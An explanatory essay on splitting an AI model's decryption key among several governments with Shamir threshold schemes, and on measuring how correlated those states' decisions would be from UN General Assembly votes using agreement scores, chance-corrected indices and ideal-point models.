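# Measuring how correlated states' key-holding decisions would be, using UN voting alignment

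## How several states can share a key, and why independence matters

Multinational key-sharing is a proposed way of controlling who can run an advanced AI model. The developer encrypts the model, splits the decryption key into pieces and gives one piece to each of several governments, the key-holders. A set number of them must combine their pieces before anyone can use the model. This is meant to stop any single state from taking the model for itself or denying it to the rest.

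This protection assumes that the governments sharing a key decide independently. Nine governments that usually follow one another provide fewer than nine separate checks. States leave a long public record of whom they side with in their UN General Assembly votes, the alliance treaties they sign, and the sanctions they join or stay out of. An analyst can use that record to estimate how often key-holders would decide alike, and so how many separate checks they provide.

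### What the key protects

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. Encrypting the weights makes a copy useless without the key. The key is tiny compared with the weights, so it is much easier to guard and divide.

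Most governments have no frontier model of their own to protect. They use models that run on a foreign company's servers, under a foreign government's laws. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, and warn that leading states could threaten the others with degraded service or a full cut-off. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two new models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned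 the next day.

Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the episode increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty. Holding a share of a key would only partly address Europe's fears. It would give a government a say over decryption, but no government could decrypt the model with one share, and the computers running the decrypted model would remain subject to whichever state houses them.

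### How a key splits into shares

The mathematics of sharing a key is old and secure. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. This would take 462 ordinary padlocks, because every possible group of five needs a lock that none of them can open, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses a curve instead of padlocks.

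In the simplest case, any two holders can decrypt together. Suppose the key is the number 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first three holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16, and any further holders receive the heights at the next values of x. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can redraw it and read the key from its height at x = 0. One holder alone can't find the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0.

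If three holders must agree, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a random polynomial of degree m − 1 gives an m-of-n threshold, meaning that any m of the n key-holders can decrypt and fewer than m cannot. Shamir does the arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime, so every candidate key is equally likely to someone holding only m − 1 shares. More computing power does not help that person, because those shares contain no information about the key.

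A treaty could give some states more influence than others by letting them hold several shares. Shamir gives the example of a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque, where the president holds three, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. However, the threshold applies only when the holders reconstruct the key. Anyone who keeps a copy of the key, or of the decrypted weights, no longer needs the other holders. Shamir's cheque-signing machine destroys its temporary copy of the key after each use, and a multinational scheme would need hardware that all the key-holders trust to do the same.

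### The two coalition sizes

A threshold creates two kinds of group that a designer has to worry about. The first is a colluding coalition, which is large enough to decrypt against the agreement's rules and so has a nominal minimum size of m.

A blocking coalition is a group of key-holders large enough to prevent decryption by refusing. If b of the n key-holders refuse, n − b remain willing. They fail only if n − b is smaller than m, which means b is larger than n − m. The smallest blocking coalition therefore has n − m + 1 members.

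The two group sizes always sum to n + 1, because m + (n − m + 1) = n + 1. With nine key-holders, the sum is ten. Raising m by one therefore adds one state to the group needed for misuse and removes one from the group needed for obstruction, so no choice of m makes both harder.

| Threshold, nine key-holders | States needed to collude | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
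| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

A recent accident illustrates the bottom row on a small scale. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main scholarly society for cryptographers, ran its 2025 election with three trustees, all of whom had to contribute a piece of the key before anyone could read the results. One trustee lost his piece. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association had to void the vote. According to a news article by Turner, it then adopted a 2-of-3 threshold. This raised the number of trustees needed to block from one to two and lowered the number needed to collude from three to two. Nobody meant to obstruct the election, and a blocking coalition needs no common purpose, because lost keys, a paralysed cabinet or a slow parliament can block as effectively as a deliberate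 refusal.

### Forethought's nine members

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a concrete version of this for governments. They would jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Five of the nine founding members, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decryption would require two thirds of the members to agree. That makes m = 6, so any six members can decrypt and any four can block.

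The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the US, for instance if it took over the project's data centres once AGI existed. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the US would still need five of the other eight key-holders to unlock the weights after such a takeover, so any four of them could block it by refusing.

The key also works differently from the project's votes, which are allocated by equity. The US would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The US could therefore pass routine decisions alone and veto major ones, which need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. But it has only one of the nine shares of the key, and no veto over its use. Six other members could decrypt without it, so the scheme, which is meant to restrain the US, also leaves it exposed to its partners. If those six decrypted the model to deploy it, which is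 a major decision, they would be breaking the project's rules and would be a colluding coalition in exactly the sense above.

The proposal is tentative. It describes itself as work in progress, makes the split key conditional on technical feasibility, and has no clause on the key in its draft treaty. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests splitting the key with Shamir's method. It also concedes that the US might not tolerate a companion measure, kill switches on the data centres that the leaders of all nine members could use. Under a milder variant, each member would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. US negotiators who objected to the switches might well object to the split key too.

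### Signatures on chips

A second design puts the threshold in the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that can check what the chip does and, if configured to, restrict it. For example, the processor might block training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed a safety test. The rules would be in updatable software, and the chip would accept new ones only if some important states, or a large majority of all participating states, had signed them. Each state signs with its own key rather than holding part of a shared one, and the chip counts the signatures. The method for working out which coalitions can meet the threshold is the same as with a split key.

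An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the series, covers who should sign. In its basic configuration, every member of a small set of "approvers", which are major states or groups of states, must sign each update, so a single refusal blocks it (the n-of-n case). Aarne and Petrie argue that a larger and more varied set of approvers protects better against abuse, but that it acts more slowly and its most risk-tolerant member sets the level of caution for everybody. They also suggest that smaller states could join as a bloc with one collective signature. This would account for correlation by counting states that are expected to act together as one signer.

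Refusal does more damage in this design than in Forethought's. Updates expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a valid one locks down, or falls back on a restrictive set of baseline rules if the designers manage to build one. An approver could therefore threaten to halt AI computing for all participants by withholding its signature. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie add a lower threshold for prolonging the current rules, but the trade-off remains. If one signature is enough to prolong them, a state can publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. If the threshold is higher, a few states can again threaten a halt. With three approvers and a majority requirement, two of them can make demands of the third.

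They also consider ordinary k-of-n voting among all member states (their k is the m used here), but object that members could collude. A controlling majority could write a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country, or try to force a leading developer to share its technology. They expect major states to hold out for enough votes to block a rule on their own. They give that number as n − k, but it should be n − k + 1, because if n − k votes are missing, k remain, which is enough to pass the rule. Their example of three approvers agrees with the corrected count, since blocking under a 2-of-3 rule takes two votes.

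A footnote in the same appendix comes closest to addressing the problem of independence. It points out that a state's votes could go to several representatives who are free to disagree, but the state would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. Handing out more shares therefore does not by itself produce more independent decisions. The same reasoning applies less strictly between states, when one government has both a reason and the means to make others decide as it does. Neither the appendix nor Forethought's proposal measures the extent of this influence.

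### Decision correlation

Measuring it requires a definition. Suppose two key-holders, A and B, have each considered the same 100 requests to decrypt. (The figures are invented.)

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A refuses | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each state approves half the time. If they decided independently, each of the four inner cells would hold about 25 requests, and the two states would match on 50. In fact they match on 80. Decision correlation expresses how much more often two states make the same choice than their separate rates of saying yes would produce, on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual formula takes the share of requests that both approve, subtracts the share expected under independence, and divides by a term that puts the result on that scale:

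r = (p_AB − p_A · p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two approval rates and p_AB is the rate at which both approve. The table gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6. A value of 0 means knowing A's answer does not help predict B's. A value of 1 means they always answer alike, and −1 means they always differ.

Raw agreement is a poor substitute for correlation, because two states that approve most requests will usually match even if they decide independently. If each approves 90 requests in 100, they will both approve about 81 and both refuse about 1. They will therefore match 82% of the time, slightly more than A and B do, with a correlation of zero.

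Correlated states refuse together more often, and they also approve together more often. A and B both refuse 40 requests where independent states would both refuse 25, so they block more requests when a block needs both of them. They also both approve 40 instead of 25, and the agreement may forbid some of those requests. The effect compounds with more than two holders. A common summary is the effective number of key-holders, which is the number of independent holders that would show the same spread of decisions.

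The table doesn't show why A and B agree, and the reason affects how well their past correlation predicts how they would use a future key. One reason states agree is that they share interests. Members of Forethought's project would receive profits in proportion to their investment, so all nine would have a motive to approve a lucrative deployment. In one sense, a threshold is meant to require this kind of agreement, since each government consents for its own reasons. The agreement becomes dangerous when the states share an interest in acting against a state outside the group.

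States with different interests can still make correlated decisions if they rely on the same information. Forethought picks the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive intelligence. If a mistaken assessment that a model is safe spread through those arrangements, all five states could approve the model because of the same error. This correlation is the easiest kind to reduce, at least in principle, because key-holders could pay for separate evaluations before sharing their findings.

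States' decisions can also be correlated because one state puts pressure on another. Forethought lists levers that partners might use to bring the US into the project, including withholding chips or chip-making machines and closing their markets to American AI. It would also like the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate, so that they are a more meaningful check on the US. The US has leverage too, because a government whose economy depends on American models has to weigh the threat of being cut off, the danger that Abecassis and colleagues describe. Of the three sources of correlation, pressure is the hardest to detect in a historical record. A powerful state has little reason to use its influence on a routine vote but strong reason to use it on the decision to open an AGI's weights, so two governments may look fairly independent for decades and then act together on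 that decision.

Which states are correlated matters as much as how strongly. If the eight other founders tended to agree with each other but not with the US, the key would restrain the US better than if the eight decided independently, because once one member objected, the four refusals needed to block the key's use would be likely. If the same eight tended to follow the US, it would easily find the five partners it needed, and the 6-of-9 rule would restrain it very little. The average correlation over all pairs of members could be the same in both cases, so any estimate has to start from individual pairs of states. Since no government has yet voted on using such a key, the estimate has to rely on decisions governments have made about other things.

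## What UN votes record and how agreement between states is measured

UN General Assembly votes are the obvious place to look for such decisions because nearly every state is a member, each has one vote, and the record goes back to 1946. Calculating correlations from these votes requires several choices about data and formulas, some of which can change whether a correlation is positive or negative.

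### Which decisions leave a record

The Assembly decides on a resolution in one of three ways. In a recorded vote, or roll call, the meeting record lists each state's yes, no or abstention. This happens only if a member asks for it beforehand. In a non-recorded vote, the record gives only the totals. Most resolutions pass without a vote, usually because delegates have already negotiated a text that nobody openly opposes.

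On 5 September 2025 the Assembly approved cooperation with the African Union by 169 votes to 1, and with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China and Russia, by 120 to 27 with 28 abstentions. The voting list from Switzerland's foreign ministry (Swiss FDFA, 2025) shows that a text on revitalising the Assembly's work passed the same day without a vote. An analyst can learn a good deal about who sides with whom from the Shanghai vote, very little from the African Union vote, and nothing about individual states from the text passed without a vote.

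Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, found that the share of resolutions with a roll call on final passage varied from about 10% to almost 50% between 1945 and 2011, excluding an abnormal session in 1964.

Roll calls also contain mistakes. Since 1954 delegations have been able to tell the UN Secretariat afterwards how they had meant to vote, which corrects the record but doesn't change the result. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, describe a session on Christmas Eve 2024 that took 66 decisions, 38 of them by roll call, in two and a quarter hours. The United States voted yes on two paragraphs of a resolution about the effects of nuclear war, then reported that it had intended to vote no. Such errors, when random, pull an estimated correlation towards zero, because they make two states that would have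 matched look unrelated.

### What the datasets cover

The UN's own file is the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025), which draws on the UN Digital Library. It has 916,554 entries up to September 2025, each giving one state's vote on one resolution. It covers only resolutions that the Assembly adopted by recorded vote, so it omits drafts that failed and votes on individual paragraphs. A companion file from the Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists all 20,761 resolutions up to December 2025 with a summary of each vote, so an analyst can use it to add the resolutions adopted without a recorded vote.

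Many political scientists use a dataset that Erik Voeten maintains, which grew out of an American archive begun in the 1960s. Its coverage of failed drafts, amendments and paragraph votes is uneven. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, checked the May 2021 version against UN records. That version had no failed measures of any type between 1975 and 1996, and only 30 paragraph votes for a two-decade period in which they found 311. It also mixed votes as cast with votes as later corrected.

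Fjelstul and colleagues' *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* (UNGA-DM) covers 1946 to 2023. It holds 1.2 million individual votes and more than 22,000 decisions, including failed measures, amendments, procedural motions about a resolution and texts adopted without a vote. It records original and corrected votes separately. It leaves out procedural decisions unconnected to any resolution, and the 2022 version of the project also left out votes in the Assembly's main committees.

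Failed drafts matter more for studying key-holders than their number suggests, because they are the closest thing in the Assembly's record to a blocking coalition. In each one, enough governments voted no to block a proposal. Fjelstul and colleagues found 212 resolutions that more states opposed than supported, compared with 100 in Voeten's data.

### The agreement score and its corrections

Häge and Hug made up ten votes to resemble those of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The last row gives the size of each disagreement: 1 when one state votes yes and the other no, ½ when only one abstains, and 0 when they vote the same way or both abstain.

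| Vote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | abstain | abstain | no |
| Soviet Union | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | abstain | no | abstain | yes |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The disagreements add up to 4, an average of 0.4 per vote. Call this average D_o, for observed disagreement. The agreement score is the remainder:

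agreement = 1 − D_o = 0.6

Without half credit for abstentions the score would be 0.5, because the two states match exactly on five votes.

Signorino and Ritter proposed the S-score in 1999, and it became the standard measure in international relations. In its usual form it stretches the agreement score onto a scale from −1 to 1:

S = 1 − 2D_o = 0.2

S contains no information that the agreement score lacks. It also has a hidden assumption, which Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, brought out by rewriting it as one member of a family:

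index = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An index of 0 means that two states disagree as much as chance would produce. S fixes D_e at ½ for every pair, as though each state voted yes half the time, no half the time and never abstained. Most votes in the Assembly are yes, so chance produces less disagreement than S assumes, and S usually comes out too high.

Häge's remedy is to compute D_e from the states' actual habits. Let y, a and n be the shares of votes on which a state votes yes, abstains and votes no. Two states voting independently would disagree on average by

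D_e = y_A·n_B + n_A·y_B + ½[a_A(1 − a_B) + a_B(1 − a_A)]

Cohen's kappa puts each state's own shares into this formula. The US shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the Soviet shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so D_e is 0.26 + 0.16 = 0.42 and kappa is 1 − 0.40/0.42, or about 0.05. Scott's pi first averages the two states' shares, to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and uses the average for both, which gives a D_e of 0.40 and a pi of 0. The two states agree 60% of the time, which is about as often as they would by chance.

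The correction can change a study's results. When Häge computed S from alliance treaties, Britain looked closer to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War, because most pairs of states have no alliance and S counts every alliance that both lack as a point in common. On UN votes, S values cluster near the top of the scale, while pi and kappa values centre on zero. Häge also reran a study by Gartzke on the causes of war. With S in the model, similar states appeared significantly more likely to fight each other, but that result disappeared with pi or kappa.

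Häge prefers pi for UN votes, arguing that voting yes is no harder for a state than voting no, so a difference in how often two states vote yes reflects a real difference in policy and should lower their score. Häge and Hug later chose kappa, because the mix of topics in a given year can change one state's yes rate without changing another's. Kappa suits key-holders better because the aim is to measure how far one government's decision predicts another's once each government's general readiness to approve is known, and pi also counts differences in that readiness.

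*Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* provides ready-made scores on all three measures for UN votes from 1946 to 2015. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) describes a software package with coverage to 2022.

### Why agreement is not correlation

Votes with abstentions can be correlated by scoring a yes as 1, an abstention as ½ and a no as 0. The correlation is the covariance of the two states' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. On votes without abstentions, this is the same formula as in the previous section. For the ten votes, the correlation is −0.005/0.145, or about −0.03, so the two states have practically no correlation even though their agreement score is 0.6.

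Kappa is a close relative. In the version that squares the disagreements, which Häge mostly uses, it works out as

kappa = 2·cov / [var_A + var_B + (mean_A − mean_B)²]

where cov is the covariance and var a state's variance. The numerator has the same sign as the correlation, and the denominator is never smaller than twice the product of the standard deviations. This kappa therefore always has the same sign as the correlation and is never further from zero. On the ten votes it is also −0.03. An analyst who has only published kappas can treat their size as a lower bound on the size of the correlation, provided they use squared disagreements.

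Agreement scores give no such bound, because they are high for nearly every pair of states. *A Dynamic Additive and Multiplicative Effects Model* (Kim, Niu and colleagues, 2018) averaged the score, with half credit for abstentions, over all pairs of 97 countries for each year from 1983 to 2014. The yearly mean ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 on votes that the US State Department had listed as important, and from 0.80 to 0.89 on the rest. The two independent states in the previous section, which each approved 90% of requests, would score 0.82.

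A state that always votes the same way is the extreme case. Suppose one state votes yes every time and another votes yes on 80% of votes and no on the rest. Their agreement score is 0.8, their S is 0.6, their kappa is 0 and their pi is −0.11. Their correlation is undefined because the first state's votes have no variance, so the formula divides zero by zero. The votes therefore can't show how that state's decisions vary with any other state's.

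Replacing the missing value with 0 would wrongly count that state as an independent check. Removing the state from the correlation estimate and adjusting the threshold is better. A key-holder certain to approve turns a 6-of-9 rule into a 5-of-8 rule among the others, and one certain to refuse turns it into a 6-of-8 rule.

Abstentions need a similar adjustment. In the Assembly an abstention is a middle position. Under a key threshold only the contributed shares count, so a government that abstains or stays away has in effect refused. Recoding the table this way, the US approves seven times, the Soviet Union five times, and both approve four times. The correlation becomes

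(0.40 − 0.35) / √(0.21 × 0.25) ≈ 0.22

instead of −0.03, although no vote has changed. The recoding fits the key-holder problem better and should be the default.

Absences are harder to handle. Kim and colleagues, like most researchers, use only votes in which both states took part. Heraty and Kilby cite work by Morse and Coggins, who found that weaker states skip votes more often when the United States is on one side and Russia or China on the other. Dropping those votes removes some cases in which a government was torn between two powerful partners, which probably makes it look closer to both than it is. Counting each absence as a refusal avoids this, but it also treats a state as dissenting when it missed the vote only because its mission was understaffed.

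The estimates also need many votes. The sampling error of a correlation near zero is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 0.3 for ten votes, so −0.03 and 0.22 are statistically indistinguishable in a ten-vote sample. The State Department's list averaged 12 votes a year in the period that Kim and colleagues studied, so one year of it provides very little information about a pair of states. A decade of votes reduces the error to about 0.09, although the true error is somewhat larger because the Assembly votes on many of the same texts every year.

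### Missing consensus decisions

Measures that use only roll calls ignore at least half of the Assembly's resolutions. Häge and Hug object that two states' shared yes is the same evidence of agreement whether or not the other members also said yes. In their example, votes 1 and 2 are texts that every state supported, so a roll-call dataset would not contain them. They then imagine a second year in which the two states vote exactly as before but the other members also come round on votes 3 and 4, which drop out as well. Applying each measure to what remains gives these values:

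| Measure | All ten votes | Without votes 1–2 | Without votes 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Scott's pi | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| Correlation | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.70 |

The two states' votes are the same in every column. Only the votes of the rest of the Assembly change, and that is enough to make the two states look unrelated or strongly opposed.

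Consensus texts may hide dissent, because governments go along with texts they dislike to avoid a public defeat or because a stronger state pressures them. Häge and Hug argue that the same is true of recorded yes votes, so hidden dissent is not a reason to prefer roll calls. They add that not all consensus texts are trivial, since in 1988 the State Department began listing some among the year's most important decisions, starting with one on Afghanistan.

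Leaving out resolutions adopted by consensus lowers the estimated correlation for almost every pair of states, except those already close to perfect correlation. Whether this is an error depends on what key-holders would be deciding. If most requests were routine and the governments had settled the terms in advance, the full record would be the better guide. But designers worry about contested requests, such as one to decrypt after a member has seized the data centres, and roll-call votes resemble those more closely. It is sensible to compute the correlation both ways and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

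### The choice of agenda

UN members are selective about which issues they put to a vote. UN Watch's *2025 UNGA Resolutions on Israel vs. Rest of the World* (2025) counts 173 resolutions against Israel from 2015 to 2024 and 80 against all other countries combined. UN Watch is an advocacy group that objects to this imbalance. IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, concludes that roll-call data give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority and too little to areas of consensus.

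For a group like Forethought's nine founders, repeated votes on issues that divide the US from its partners, such as the Middle East, lower the estimated correlation between the US and those partners and raise the partners' estimated correlation with each other. By 2014, the model of Kim and colleagues places the US and Israel some way from other countries, including America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia. This would make the key look like a better restraint on the US than it is, because partners that vote together against the US on Middle East resolutions might still follow it on AI.

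A single objector can also shift the data by forcing a roll call on a text that would otherwise pass without a vote. In March 2026 the Assembly voted 150 to 1, with one abstention, to create an International Coffee Day, and 143 to 1 to create an International Wellness Day (Swiss FDFA, 2026). Each such vote adds a shared yes for thousands of pairs of states, which raises their correlation. It also adds a disagreement between the objector and every other voting state.

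Chance correction reduces the problem because pi and kappa adjust for years in which two states happened to face many agreeable or many divisive texts. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten instead use recurring texts to make states' ideal points, their estimated positions on a policy scale, comparable across years. Häge and Hug object that this assumes a single dimension of conflict that stays the same over time. Neither method can recover positions on subjects that never come to a vote. A simpler safeguard is to compute the correlation for each topic and average the results, so that twenty resolutions on one conflict don't count twenty times as much as one resolution on technology.

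### Cheap votes

Most Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a government can support one without spending money or changing its laws. IGCC describes roll calls as acts of political signalling more than of global governance. Opening the weights of an AGI would be a very different decision from voting on a resolution.

The low stakes of UN votes could bias the estimate in either direction. Heraty and Kilby note that a state with little at stake may vote with its regional or political bloc, whose other members do care about the outcome. This raises measured correlation, but the state might not follow its bloc in a decision with real consequences. Low stakes also let allies disagree in public without much consequence, and overworked delegations sometimes press the wrong button, both of which lower measured correlation. The estimate is probably too high for states in disciplined blocs and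 more likely too low for close allies that feel secure enough to differ on symbolic texts. Sanctions are a better test of this bias than any adjustment to the votes, because the governments that impose them bear some of the harm.

Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding state preferences with text as data*, use speeches instead of votes. They collected 7,314 statements from the debate that opens each Assembly session, covering 1970 to 2014. They argue that governments speak more freely than they vote, because no resolution depends on a speech and aid donors and voting blocs exert less pressure. A German diplomat told them that the speeches are "the most sovereign thing" a country does as a UN member. However, speeches commit governments to even less than votes do, and governments use them tactically. Speeches may be most useful here for comparison with votes. If two governments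 vote alike but speak differently, pressure is a more likely explanation for their votes than shared interests.

### Aid and pressure

Governments with money can influence how others vote. Since 1983, US law has required the State Department to identify the year's key votes and the aid agency to consider countries' records on them. Researchers can therefore look for signs of pressure by comparing how countries vote on key and ordinary votes. A country responding to pressure should move towards the US mainly on key votes, while one that just shares American views should side with the US on both.

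Kilby used this difference in a 2011 study of the Asian Development Bank. He took each borrower's alignment with the US on important votes, subtracted its alignment on other votes, and tested whether this extra alignment predicted the loan money the country received the following year. He did the same for Japan, which has always supplied the bank's president. In the original data, extra alignment with the US predicted larger loans (a coefficient of 2.06, t = 3.3) and extra alignment with Japan did not. When Fjelstul and colleagues repeated the analysis with their more complete votes, the US coefficient fell to 0.66 and was no longer statistically significant, while Japan's rose to 2.55 (t = 2.3). The outcome is the logarithm of the loans, so on the new figures a country whose extra alignment with Japan rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be predicted to receive about 29% more.

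The same group checked another Kilby study, on how fast the World Bank approves projects, and got a firmer result. Countries that sided with the US on important votes got quicker approval in both datasets, and the effect was larger in the newer data (−1.75, compared with −1.14 in the older data, where a negative number means fewer days).

Earlier work by Alesina and Dollar compared aid with overall voting agreement, and its result depends more on how one measures agreement. Häge and Hug reran the analysis of US aid in five-year periods, with 358 observations. The link between voting with the US and receiving its aid was negative and insignificant when they computed S from roll calls, but positive and significant (coefficient 3.66, standard error 1.41) when they used kappa and included consensus decisions.

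All of these regressions show that more money goes to states that vote with the donor, which could mean that donors buy support or that they reward friends. Dreher and Jensen's 2013 study, as summarised by Heraty and Kilby, is better evidence of pressure. It finds that after a change of leader, countries often move towards the US on key votes and much less on others. New leaders seem to be repairing relations through the votes that Washington watches. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, points out that major recipients of US aid are among the countries that vote with the US least. That is true of their overall support, but aid may still win a few votes from a country that usually disagrees.

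Vote buying raises the measured correlation between a donor and its clients, and among clients of the same donor. Removing that effect would be a mistake if the donor could use the same leverage over the key. But Forethought's nine members are all rich, and none depends on American aid. The US is unlikely to use its other leverage on routine votes, so UN votes probably understate how correlated the members' decisions about the key would be under pressure. A rough check is to compute each partner's correlation with the US separately for the votes the State Department labels important and for the rest. A higher correlation on the important votes would be a warning sign.

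### Votes in committee

One of the General Assembly's six main committees debates most texts before they reach the full Assembly, and every member state sits on each committee. Fjelstul and colleagues left committee votes out of their data because the full Assembly normally repeats the committee's final decision. But an amendment that fails in committee usually goes no further, so votes on it appear in none of the three datasets.

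Monroe, Monroe and Hu (2025) show that these amendment votes give more precise estimates of policy position for states away from the centre. A plausible reason is that such states vote the same way on almost every finished text, a milder version of the always-yes problem. Amendments divide members along different lines, revealing differences that do not appear in the final vote.

Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so a more precise measure should raise the estimate for outlying states that usually side with each other and push it further below zero for those that usually oppose each other. Among the nine founders, this matters most for the United States, which the key is meant to restrain. Amendment votes are also more like the bargaining that would surround a key, where governments would argue over the conditions for decryption before anyone contributed a share.

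## Ideal points and how they yield correlated decisions

The correlations in the previous section depend on which resolutions the Assembly happened to vote on, and key-holders would face different questions. An ideal-point model separates states' positions from the agenda. It uses the full voting record to estimate each state's position on a scale and each vote's parameters. An analyst can then keep the positions, replace the UN's agenda with a guess about the requests key-holders would receive, and calculate how often two states would make the same choice.

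### The model step by step

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, set out the version that has become standard for UN votes. State i has a position θ in year t, and its support for the text of vote v is

support = β_v·θ_it + noise

The noise is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1 that represents everything else affecting the government's decision. The vote's discrimination, β_v, measures how sharply the vote divides states along the scale. A state votes yes if its support is above the upper of two cutpoints, votes no if its support is below the lower one, and abstains if its support is in between.

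Suppose a vote has a discrimination of 1 and cutpoints at −0.5 and 0.5. A state at position 2 has a 93% chance of voting yes, a 6% chance of abstaining and a 1% chance of voting no. A state at −1 has a 7% chance of voting yes, a 24% chance of abstaining and a 69% chance of voting no. If the discrimination were −1, the state at 2 would be the more likely of the two to vote no. If it were 0, every state would have the same chances, so the vote would give no information about their positions. A popular resolution has low cutpoints, so nearly every state votes yes.

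Nobody can observe the states' positions or the vote parameters directly, so a computer estimates them together. It starts from guessed positions, draws vote parameters that fit the recorded votes, draws new positions that fit those parameters, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of a state's later draws is its ideal point for the year, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. The scale has no natural zero, unit or direction. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, re-estimated the model on votes up to 2025 and set all three by giving the positions a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with the US above Russia.

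If the US opposes more resolutions this year than last, its policy may have changed, or the Assembly may have voted on more texts that the US would always have opposed. To compare years, the model relies on the many resolutions that come back every year in nearly the same words, and assumes that each keeps the same discrimination and cutpoints. A state that changes its vote on one of these has probably changed its position. Chupilkin matched 1,360 of 5,555 resolutions across years. In Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S.* (2026), Voeten uses such resolutions to argue that the US moved away from its allies in 2025, rather than the allies moving away from the US.

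The model also smooths its estimates over time. It assumes that a state's position in one year equals its position the year before plus a small random step, so a few odd votes don't move it far, but the estimates may register a sudden break in policy too slowly. Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025) point out in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* that the variance of such random walks also accumulates. This can exaggerate positions towards the end of a series, as it has for US Supreme Court justices late in their careers. That is a problem for a key-sharing treaty, because the most recent positions matter most.

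### What the scale measures

Bailey and colleagues interpret the scale as measuring a state's position towards the US-led liberal order. They argue that ideal points separate real changes in policy from noise better than voting-similarity scores do, are more comparable over time, and depend less on the agenda. In one of their examples, which the blog post *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe* recounts, similarity scores make Washington and Moscow look more alike during parts of the Cold War than after it. They also found that the choice of measure affects conclusions about the democratic peace, the claim that democracies rarely fight each other.

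Chupilkin's study is a clear example of S-scores and ideal points giving different results. He had four AI models vote on the text of all 5,555 resolutions, as if they were extra members of the Assembly. OpenAI's GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, its average S-score for 2001–2025 was highest with China, which also votes yes most of the time, but its ideal point was closest to Russia's. The results differ because the ideal-point model gives more weight to the votes that divide states.

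That weighting helps place states on a scale, but it has a drawback for the key-holder problem. *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation* (Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues, 2025) explains that near-unanimous votes barely affect the positions. Yet if governments approve and refuse many of the same requests because the merits are obvious, their decisions are correlated whatever their positions. The cutpoints contain this information, so an analyst who takes only the positions from a published file misses part of the correlation.

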